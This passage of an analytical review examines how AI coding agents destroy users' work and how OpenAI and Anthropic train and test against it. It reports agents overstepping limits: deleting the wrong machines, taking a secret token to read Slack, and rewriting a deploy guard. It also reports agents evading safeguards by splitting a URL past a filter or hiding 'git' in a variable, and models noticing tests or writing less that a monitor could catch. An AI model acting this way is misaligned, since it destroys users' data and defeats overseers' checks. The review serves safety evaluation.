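The result also depends heavily on what researchers count as a failure. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied 3,864 bugs from the issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent. They looked for defects in the tools, so they used only closed issues and removed reports they attributed to misuse or configuration errors. They also generally didn't count a model's one-off mistake as a bug, so their figures might not include a case where an agent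 misreads a question and runs `git reset --hard`.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked reports of 253 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 against the most detailed source found for each, such as a company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 as recorded. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

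Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm outside tests and demonstrations, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm. The lost data included live databases, emails and photos as well as code. There was no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents.

Their catalogue also lists a cause for each of its 67 eligible incidents with coding agents, including demonstrations. In 31 of these, the cause was a malicious component or an instruction planted in something the agent read. In 21 of the other 36, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong path or environment. Wang and colleagues attributed only 2 to a recovery attempt that escalated into the harm, although failed repairs are prominent in the forum posts. They assigned each incident a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, so they may have classified some failed repairs under another cause. Or people may post about failed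 repairs on forums more often than journalists write about them.

Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more careless, but more people were also using them, for longer tasks, and reporters had started looking for such stories. We can't separate these explanations without knowing the number of sessions in each year.

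*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories and identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the result was extra effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage. The forum posts make irreversible damage look more common because they consist almost entirely of disasters.

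The study still doesn't give a rate of lost work. A language model assigned the severity labels, and on a sample of 100 episodes it agreed with the experts only 64% of the time. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, and who may be more careful than most or work on projects with less at stake. The study also leaves out any loss the developer didn't mention to the agent, and someone who finds an afternoon's work missing might well close the chat and look for a backup.

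## Can a model be trained not to overwrite or revert other people's changes?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the rollout. This tendency would explain some of these losses. OpenAI responded by training its models to leave such edits alone. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain the fullest public account of this kind of training. The models improved on OpenAI's tests, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training. Two of the same models were also very bad at undoing their own changes without undoing the user's.

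### Putting somebody else in the repository

OpenAI doesn't explain why user edits had this effect. A likely reason is that an agent in training is usually alone in its repository. If a file there changes unexpectedly, one of the agent's own commands almost certainly changed it, and resetting the file is an easy way to return to a known state. The reset does no harm because nobody else's work is at stake, so training would make it more likely over many rollouts. On a user's machine, the same reset can destroy hours of edits.

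For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. It describes the procedure in two sentences, so the details below come from the billing example and not from the card:

1. The agent gets a coding task, such as splitting `invoice.py` into two files, and starts to read and edit.
2. The simulated user makes an edit that conflicts with the agent's work. It might correct the tax rate in `invoice.py` after the agent has read the file.
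3. The agent runs into the change, perhaps because a patch no longer applies or a test gives a different total. It can keep the new rate and carry on, ask about it, or get rid of it.
4. If the agent did not revert the user's change during the rollout, it receives a reward.

The reward depends on what happens to the user's edit, not on which command the agent ran, because an agent can easily lose an edit without touching git. Suppose the agent reads `invoice.py`, the user then changes the tax rate in it, and the agent writes its own version of the whole file back to disk. The user's change is lost. Training discourages this as long as the grader counts it as a revert, whereas a list of forbidden git commands wouldn't catch it. Codex's sandbox wouldn't prevent it either, because by default it blocks edits to files outside the current workspace, and the user's edits are inside it.

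An agent that does nothing never reverts anybody's changes, so this reward only makes sense alongside another one for completing the task. The model will keep overwriting the user's edits if preserving them counts for too little, and will learn to give up at the first sign of a conflict if it counts for too much. OpenAI hasn't published the relative weights of the two rewards.

The simulated user makes its edits during the rollout, but much of the work that people on the forums reported losing existed before the agent started. An agent can detect a mid-task edit more easily, because if a line changes between two reads of a file and none of the agent's own commands touched it, someone else must have changed it. Earlier uncommitted edits are already part of the files when the agent first reads them, so it has to check `git status` before its own first edit to find out about them. Training on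 mid-task edits may carry over to earlier ones, but OpenAI reports no separate test of this. It did find that GPT-5.5 treated pre-existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did, which is not encouraging.

### Did the training raise the scores?

To check the training, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. Scores range from 0 to 1, presumably the share of attempts in which the model destroyed nothing. The table gives the scores from three cards: the December 2025 addendum, the GPT-5.5 card from April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July. In the two later cards, OpenAI warns that scores for older models may differ from those published at launch because it tests newer versions of them, so only scores in the same column are safe to compare.

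| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.73 |

In the December column, GPT-5.2-Codex scores only 0.01 higher than the model before it. OpenAI presents the test as a measure of whether the training worked, but a difference this small can't show that it did. A score p from n independent attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.04 for a score of 0.76 and 100 attempts. To separate 0.75 from 0.76 at the usual 95% level, OpenAI would have needed around 14,000 attempts per model, and it doesn't say how many it made.

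The scores had also been rising before that, from 0.66 to 0.75 over three models, so something other than the training described in the card may have been helping. The card describes this training only for GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI may already have used a version of the simulated user on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In that case the training did more than this comparison suggests.

The rise from 0.76 to 0.88 in the April column is far more impressive, because the share of failed attempts fell by half. But OpenAI changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from training. It again trained GPT-5.3-Codex with the simulated user, and according to that model's card, it also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

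OpenAI probably included those instructions when it ran the test. In the July card, OpenAI says it evaluated earlier models with additional prompting meant to keep avoidance high, though it doesn't list which ones. GPT-5.2-Codex has the same 0.76 in both cards, although the instructions were introduced with its successor. The April column may therefore compare a model without the instructions to one with them. The cards don't show how much of the 12-point gain came from training, which is the only part a user would keep in a different harness.

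The instructions also affect what a high score means. An agent that stops to ask a question presumably passes, because it has overwritten nothing. Stopping is right when the user is there to answer, but it isn't much help to someone who left the agent to work on a six-hour job overnight.

GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 score in the same range as GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI would have needed about 500 attempts per model to tell 0.86 from 0.90. Even at the best score in the column, one attempt in ten ends in a loss. The test is deliberately difficult, with user changes that the July card describes as "adversarially injected" into the task, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be lower.

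### Undoing only its own changes

OpenAI observes that destructive actions can be particularly common when an agent reverts or cleans up files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after a long rollout while protecting "implicit, simulated user work". "Implicit" presumably means that nobody tells the agent which changes are the user's. OpenAI described this training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and again for GPT-5.5.

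The task is much harder than leaving an edit alone, because the agent has to know which edits are someone else's. If the user corrects a tax rate while the agent is refactoring the billing program, `git restore .` would remove both sets of edits, and `git diff` would list them without showing who made which.

The agent has to work out which changes are its own from the record of its commands, but that record may be incomplete. A formatting tool that the agent ran may have changed hundreds of lines without printing any of them. The harness may also have shortened the conversation, a technique that OpenAI credits for some of GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement on long tasks.

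The April card also has scores for this skill, from tests on what OpenAI calls challenging, long-rollout traces. The last column repeats the card's avoidance scores.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

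GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoidance but only 0.01 on perfect reversion, which shows that a model can be good at leaving unexpected edits alone and still be very bad at separating its own work from the user's. Anyone who saw only the avoidance score would badly overestimate how safe it was to ask this model to undo its own changes.

It seems more likely that GPT-5.3-Codex reverted far too much than that its avoidance training made it reluctant to revert anything. A model that refused to revert would at least have kept the user's work, and GPT-5.3-Codex kept it in only 8% of attempts.

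OpenAI doesn't define the two reversion measures. Judging by their names, a perfect reversion removes all of the agent's changes and nothing else, while the user's work can survive even if the agent leaves some of its own changes behind. The low early scores support this reading. A hard reset followed by `git clean` removes nearly everything an agent has left uncommitted, so a careless model could score well on perfect reversion if that measure ignored the user's work.

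On that reading, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept the user's work in 53 of every 100 attempts, and in only 18 did it also remove all of its own. GPT-5.5 kept the user's work in 57 and also removed all of its own in 52. The newer model was therefore much more thorough at removing its own changes but barely better at protecting the user's. OpenAI would have needed about 1,200 attempts per model to be confident that the increase from 53% to 57% was a real improvement.

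GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43 of 100 attempts. OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, but a user would be wise to commit their own changes before asking GPT-5.5 to undo a long session.

The reversion scores are nevertheless the best evidence in these cards that such training works. OpenAI describes no reversion training for GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex, and both scored very poorly. GPT-5.4 Thinking is the first model for which it does describe such training, and with that model the share of attempts that preserved the user's work rose from 8% to 53%. A jump that large is very unlikely to be noise unless the test was tiny. GPT-5.4 Thinking differs from GPT-5.3-Codex in other ways too, so the training may not account for the whole gain. But general progress doesn't explain the pattern well, because GPT-5.3-Codex was newer and more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex and still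 did worse on both reversion measures.

### Dropping the cautious prompt

A prompt that makes the agent check with the user protects the user's files but interrupts the work. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of price. OpenAI tried to train them to avoid overwriting users' changes and to work more autonomously, without extra cautious prompting. The card doesn't explain how this training differed from the earlier kind.

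The July card also introduces a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if the model avoided overwriting anything and completed the task correctly. Dividing this score by the avoidance score gives the share of attempts without overwriting in which the model also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance with a correct result | Avoiding runs that also finished |
|---|---|---|---|
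| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Out of 100 attempts, GPT-5.5 overwrote something in 12, left the user's changes alone but failed the task in 44, and preserved the changes and completed the task in the other 44. Sol also did both in 44, but overwrote something in 17. OpenAI accurately describes Sol's avoidance score of 0.83 as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, but for users the difference means about 40% more overwrites. OpenAI would have needed roughly 400 attempts per model to show that this difference isn't chance. The same card does report that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

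OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the cautious prompt in this comparison, so it's unclear whether training has replaced the prompt. If GPT-5.5 had the prompt and Sol did not, training achieved most of the prompt's effect, though Sol scored about five points lower. Users also got the same number of finished tasks with less interruption in that case. If neither model had the prompt, Sol is a little worse at leaving users' changes alone. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.90 in April to 0.88 in July, which could reflect a rerun without the prompt or ordinary variation between versions. If removing the prompt lowered the score by only two points, the prompt can't have mattered much for GPT-5.5.

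In either case, the GPT-5.6 scores are OpenAI's clearest evidence that a model will avoid most overwrites without special instructions to be careful. Sol avoided them in 83% of attempts, which is closer to a habit than anything OpenAI had shown for the earlier models. However, Codex still gives every model general instructions, and OpenAI hasn't published scores from other harnesses.

The stricter measure is more useful, because a model can't raise its score by stopping to ask or by doing nothing. But the runs that avoided an overwrite and still failed are hard to interpret. The task may have been too difficult even without a conflict, since OpenAI describes the tasks as challenging. The model may have stopped and waited for an answer that never came. Or it may have kept the user's edit and built something around it that didn't work.

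OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by running the same tasks with no injected edits, a control the card doesn't include. If GPT-5.5 completed about half of them in that run, then protecting the user's changes barely lowers its completion rate. If it completed 90%, then conflicts with users are a serious obstacle to finishing tasks, and the avoidance score doesn't reflect most of that effect.

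Model size also seems to matter. Luna, the cheapest of the three, overwrote something in 27 of 100 attempts and got both parts right in 32. OpenAI notes that its larger models generally do better at completing complex tasks while avoiding edit conflicts. A user who switches to a cheaper model for a long routine job may lose some protection for their files as well as some coding ability.

### What the reward leaves out

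OpenAI doesn't report an ablation that trains the same model with and without the simulated user and compares the scores. That would answer most of the doubts about the December and April columns. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many rollouts included a simulated user, or whether the simulated user in the test behaves like the one in training. If they behave alike, a model could score well by learning to recognise that style of interference, but real users might interfere differently.

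OpenAI describes no reward for making a commit first, and being careful could even lower an agent's score. Suppose the agent commits the user's new tax rate on a separate branch, restores the old rate in `invoice.py` to find out why a test fails, and then puts the new one back. The commit keeps the new rate safe throughout, but a strict grader could still count restoring the old rate as a revert. OpenAI hasn't explained how its grader treats such cases.

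An agent could undo only its own changes much more easily if it committed them separately as it went. `git revert` could then remove those commits and leave the user's edits in place, and git would report a conflict wherever both had changed the same lines. The agent would need to keep the user's edits out of its commits, which is simplest in a separate worktree. It could then look up its changes in git even after the harness had shortened the conversation. Some of OpenAI's models may have learned to do this, because rewarding an agent for clean reversion encourages it to keep good records, but the cards report only whether the reversion succeeded, not how the models did it.

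The training is therefore meant mainly to protect other people's changes. Reversion training also helps make the agent's own work undoable, because the agent learns to remove its changes, but it does not help preserve good intermediate versions.

The newer cards make it hard to track these skills over time. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards gave overwrite and reversion scores in their model-safety sections, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives none in that section or in its appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the always-on agents called dots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also have no section on accidental data destruction among their model-safety tests.

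OpenAI may have made the old training part of a broader approach. It says it used varied examples to teach Astra what common sense looks like for an agent, and that it penalises unauthorised actions whenever they come up in training. The Astra card includes destructive actions in its tests of simulated workplaces and replayed coding sessions, but it has no separate score for leaving a user's edits alone or for undoing only the agent's own. The card therefore doesn't show whether Astra would do better than GPT-5.5 at undoing a long session without losing the user's work.

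## How often do current models still take destructive actions when tested?

Besides overwriting a user's edits, a coding agent can delete the wrong folder, kill somebody's running job or change a live database. Anthropic and OpenAI both test for this wider class of mistakes. Their newer models seldom make them in invented situations, and very seldom in replays of ordinary coding work. But in mid-2026 each company released a flagship model that did worse than a recent predecessor.

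### A simulated production system

Anthropic built one of its tests for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The test puts the model partway through a task that it must finish under time pressure, with nobody to ask, and that is hard to finish without unauthorised side effects. As a hypothetical example, an agent might need disk space on a billing server before tonight's invoices run, and find that another team's backups fill most of the disk. A second model simulates the output of every command, so nothing real can break.

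A model can fail this test by being "destructive", which means doing something like deleting the backups, or "ineffective", which means giving up without looking properly for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of attempts and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of notes on the system card, adds these up to a failure rate of 0.8%, and gives totals of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. The older models' totals also combine both kinds of failure, so destructive actions alone could have fallen by more or less than the totals suggest.

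A score this low is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was asked to end one evaluation and took down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw more incidents with this model than with earlier ones, which it attributes mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in the model's early versions.

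### Replaying sessions that went wrong

Anthropic's other test uses internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had acted destructively without permission, for example with a forceful git operation. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive step and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action. Another model then judged whether that action was destructive.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both chose a destructive action less than half the time. Anthropic published the rates as a bar chart, and secondary sources differ on the values. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. *Claude Code*, a page from the same set of notes, repeats those ranges but also gives about 15% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.6 in sessions that Opus 4.6 had originally run. The bars show clearly destructive and borderline actions in different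 shades, so the 15% figure may leave out the borderline ones. On any of these readings, Mythos Preview was destructive about half as often as Opus 4.6, or a little less.

The result depends heavily on which models' sessions Anthropic replays. Each session was chosen because a particular model did something destructive in it. If that model is tested again, it faces situations where it has already failed, whereas other models face situations chosen for a different model's failures. Anthropic tries to reduce this bias by drawing sessions from several Opus and Mythos versions and averaging the results, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one model with two levels of safeguards). A new model that fails in new kinds of situations would still look better than it is, because no recordings of those situations exist yet.

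The Mythos 5 test also lets each model take up to eight actions instead of one. The limit is eight because under 2% of runs in preliminary experiments had their first destructive command after the eighth action. Commands that read files return the real files from the original session, and Opus 4.7 simulates everything else. Opus 4.7 also scores the actions from 0 to 10, without seeing the tested model's reasoning or commentary.

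Mythos 5 took destructive actions about as often as Mythos Preview, and both did so more often than Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused tended to spread further, for example to a shared database and not just local code. It also bypassed guardrails and went beyond the user's request more often than Opus 4.8. These differences are statistically significant, and Anthropic calls the result an apparent regression.

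Anthropic doesn't explain the regression. It had Mythos Preview check a draft of the card against internal discussions. According to that review, staff had expected some of the regressions reported in the card as a side effect of improving the model in other ways. The review doesn't identify which ones, so this regression may or may not be among them.

Anthropic adds that destructive behaviour is rare in absolute terms, since it flags only 1–2% of sessions. This presumably refers to the Claude Code sessions it searched, not to the replays. An engineer who ran ten such sessions a day would still see a flagged session every week or two.

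The later cards report no directly comparable result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no dedicated section on destructive actions, but it includes a broad audit in which one model invents situations to provoke another and a judge scores the responses. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than previously released models, but it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval (though less willing than Mythos 5). The result on human approval may matter more for protecting files, because users rarely think to forbid `git clean` in advance and so depend on the agent to stop and ask.

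### Does the model register that it is crossing a line?

Anthropic writes in its summary of the June card that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. The more detailed findings limit this to "some cases", and neither of the two cases described most fully involves destroying anything.

The evidence comes from the model's internal activity. Anthropic trained probes, simple detectors for patterns in that activity, and used them to flag suspicious transcripts. A Claude-based investigator then examined these and other misaligned transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activity at a given point in the text into a short English description. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning.

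In one case, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web address, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and the sandbox had already rejected one attempt. In its visible reasoning, the model presented the next step as a check on whether the network was reachable. But its command split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise, and the tool's description of those fragments included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In the other case, the model described an image it couldn't see, and the tool's descriptions referred to fabrication.

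Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that its descriptions show only what the model associates with a situation, not what it is reasoning about or acting on. A model that has read a lot of code would probably associate a split-up web address with dodging a filter, no matter who wrote it. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence about deliberate evasion of a block, but weak evidence about lost work. An agent that runs `git reset --hard` over a user's edits may simply believe the edits are its own.

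*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises earlier experiments in which Anthropic strengthened particular patterns in Mythos Preview's activity. Strengthening patterns linked to calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening those linked to frustration and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Strongly amplifying the patterns for unsafe actions made the model *less* likely to carry them out, apparently because the same patterns also encode that the action is bad. If these results hold up, some destructive actions happen because the model doesn't stop to think, and a habit of checking before each risky command might prevent them.

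### OpenAI's replays of internal coding work

OpenAI also replays recorded sessions, but it takes them from general internal use rather than from known accidents. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol redo that turn. A simulator with access to the original codebase returned the results of their commands. To check realism, OpenAI had a model try to pick the real session from pairs of one real session and one replay. It chose Sol's replay 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

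A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol take any such actions.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company, which is good evidence that the replays reflect real behavior. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, and has found that system prompts urging the model to keep going can make the problem worse. A similar effect may explain why the Cursor user who told an agent not to stop until it finished a refactoring lost uncommitted work.

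In one case from the real internal traffic, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped once the user objected.

The user had approved a deletion, and Sol seems to have applied that approval to the wrong machines. Committing first would have helped only if the repository was stored somewhere that survived, or if Sol had pushed the commit elsewhere. Asking the user when the names didn't match would have been a better safeguard.

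For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one for every 740. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the flags cover far more than data loss, and none of the four Astra cases OpenAI describes is a deletion. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script that allowed deployments only from the main branch so that it could deploy from an unreviewed one.

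Another weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI judges misbehaviour by the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. The monitor might therefore have overstated both Sol's decline and Astra's improvement. The effect should be smaller for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI finds a monitor can usually recognise from the actions alone.

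### Office tasks and an outside test

OpenAI also tests its models on computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous, the files and records look alike and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI runs the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions that list when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

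| Model | Destructive, without policy | Destructive, with policy | Any bad outcome, without policy | Any bad outcome, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra's score without the policy is the closest thing here to evidence of a habit, because the model avoided destructive actions without being told when to ask. The policy alone brought the other three models' destructive rates to zero, so a user who always has it on gains little from Astra on this measure. These zeros don't prove that the true rates are zero. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made, and even 400 attempts without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

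The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested whether Astra stays within its assigned task, and OpenAI includes the findings in its card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

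This is very different from deleting a worktree, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which may have affected its behavior. Still, a clearer boundary cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Most of the restraint seems to have come from the instruction, which is worrying for anyone who wants restraint by default.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| Test | Starting point | What counts | Result |
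|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, simulated production | Invented and tempting | A destructive action | Mythos Preview 0.3% |
| Anthropic, first replay | Just before a known destructive step | A destructive next action | Mythos Preview about 15–25%, Opus 4.6 about 40–48% |
| OpenAI, replay | General internal coding work | Severe misbehaviour of any kind in the last turn | Sol 0.135%, Astra 0.063% |
| OpenAI, workplace test without policy | Invented and ambiguous | A destructive outcome | Sol 2.9%, Astra 0.0% |
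| OpenAI, warnings | Just after an error or warning blocks the way | Trying to get round it | Sol 64%, Astra 19% |

Sol's results range from 0.135% to 64%, so a single number would not describe its behavior well. The warnings test mostly covers situations where persisting does little harm. In OpenAI's overwrite test, Sol overwrote something in 17% of attempts.

Most of the spread in reported rates comes from how the developers chose the test situations. Suppose that one session in 500 reaches a point where a destructive shortcut is tempting, and that a model takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. A test that starts every run at such a point would report 25%, while a test that replays ordinary sessions would report 0.05% for the same model. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often these points occur, which depends on the user's work. A team that keeps everything committed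 and runs each agent in its own worktree will reach fewer of them.

The measured rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. In one instance, a security hook blocked commands such as `git`, so the model stored the word "git" in a variable and used that in its commands. If a completion is one output from the model, a session with 300 of them could have up to a 3% chance of including such an incident. Anthropic's two replay tests differ in a similar way, because a model that takes eight actions has more chances to do damage than a model that takes one.

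Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions.

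## Do agents commit and branch on their own, and could training reward it?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests measure the damage a model causes. Their published results don't show whether the model saved anything before a risky action, and a model could score perfectly without ever making a commit. Agents are fairly good at organising commits when asked. It is much less clear whether they save their work unasked, and training that grades only the finished code does little to encourage it.

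### Commits and branches in real repositories

A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, and agents now open them in large numbers. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The two groups differed most in the number of commits per pull request, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.54. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random pull request from one group has more commits than a random one from the other, minus the chance of the reverse.

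*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found most differences between the groups small in practice. It is unclear which group commits more. According to the text, people's pull requests often involve more commits, but the paper's totals work out at about 18 commits per agent pull request and 5 per human one. A few agent pull requests with very many commits could explain both, though the paper doesn't address the discrepancy.

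Neither study can show whether agents commit by habit. A pull request needs a branch and at least one commit, so the data leave out every session in which the agent made no commits. The model may not have decided to create the branch, either. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified the work of Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor by branch names that begin with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`, and the product probably sets such regular names. *Agentic Much?* (2026) relies on a co-author line that Claude Code adds to its commits by default. The line shows that the agent took part in a commit, but not who decided to make it.

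Other systems tell the agent to commit or branch. In *Git Context Controller* (2025), the system prompt explains a commit command and encourages the agent to use it at milestones, such as finishing a function. In *SwarmResearch*, by Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), a coordinating agent creates a new branch and worktree for every agent it starts. These systems show that agents will commit and branch when instructed. Testing what they do without instructions would require giving them a risky task in a repository full of uncommitted work, leaving git out of all the instructions, and counting how many save that work before their first edit. None of these studies did that.

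### Splitting a finished change into commits

Researchers have measured how well agents use git more thoroughly than whether they commit and branch without being told to. In preliminary runs for *GitGoodBench* (2025), an early benchmark of git tasks, an agent with plain terminal access made no meaningful progress. It struggled especially with git's interactive commands, so the researchers built special tools for it.

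Newer agents can do quite demanding work on commits. For *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) took 800 sequences of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects and squashed each into one large change. The agent gets this change as a list of hunks (blocks of neighbouring changed lines) and has to sort them into an ordered series of commits without seeing the original history.

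The benchmark scores the sorting with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the agent and the original developer agree on whether two hunks belong in the same commit. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random sorting scores about 0.

A second score measures more directly how easily work can be undone. The researchers reverted one commit at a time, reran the tests, and calculated the share of test failures that appeared under only one of the reverts. If this share is high, someone can usually remove one piece of work without disturbing the others. The researchers could calculate the score for 151 of the 800 sequences.

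| Who sorted the hunks | Agreement with the developer | Failures confined to one commit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.827 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 | 0.780 |
| A rule: one commit per file | 0.34 | |
| The original developers | | 0.922 |

GPT-5.4 often grouped hunks differently from the developers, but its commits were almost as easy to revert individually as theirs. Two of the four agents did worse than the rule of one commit per file. Typical mistakes were lumping together unrelated edits in the same file and grouping a test with the nearest edit instead of the one it tested.

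The agents never used git in this benchmark. Lin and colleagues removed the `.git` directory and asked the agents to list a clean series of commits. The scores therefore measure how well agents judge which changes belong together when asked, after the work is finished.

A commit is also a poor place to return to if the program doesn't run there. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that replaces one storage backend with another. One edit changes the list of available backends, and another changes the default. If these edits are in separate commits, the program crashes after the first commit, whichever edit it contains.

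The tool RucTangle has an agent propose a series of commits, then applies them in order and checks after each one that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries reordering the commits, then asks the agent to revise the plan up to twice, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the tests load. On 131 patches written by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, every version it produced passed this check, with a median of eight commits per patch. Four other methods achieved this for only 63–79% of the histories they produced.

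Jiang and colleagues then tested whether such histories help an agent repair a patch that has broken something. With the history, the success rate on 453 faulty patches rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. In a smaller test with four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse. Five of the six models also broke previously passing tests more often with the history.

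The agents with a RucTangle history also received the result of `git bisect`, which searches a history for the commit where a test began to fail. Some of the improvement probably comes from that hint. Two rival methods that supplied commits without a bisect result helped less, though their histories were also less often runnable. Still, being able to bisect is one of the benefits of having commits that run.

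Neither approach protects work in progress, because both start from the finished change and can't recover a version that the agent overwrote before finishing.

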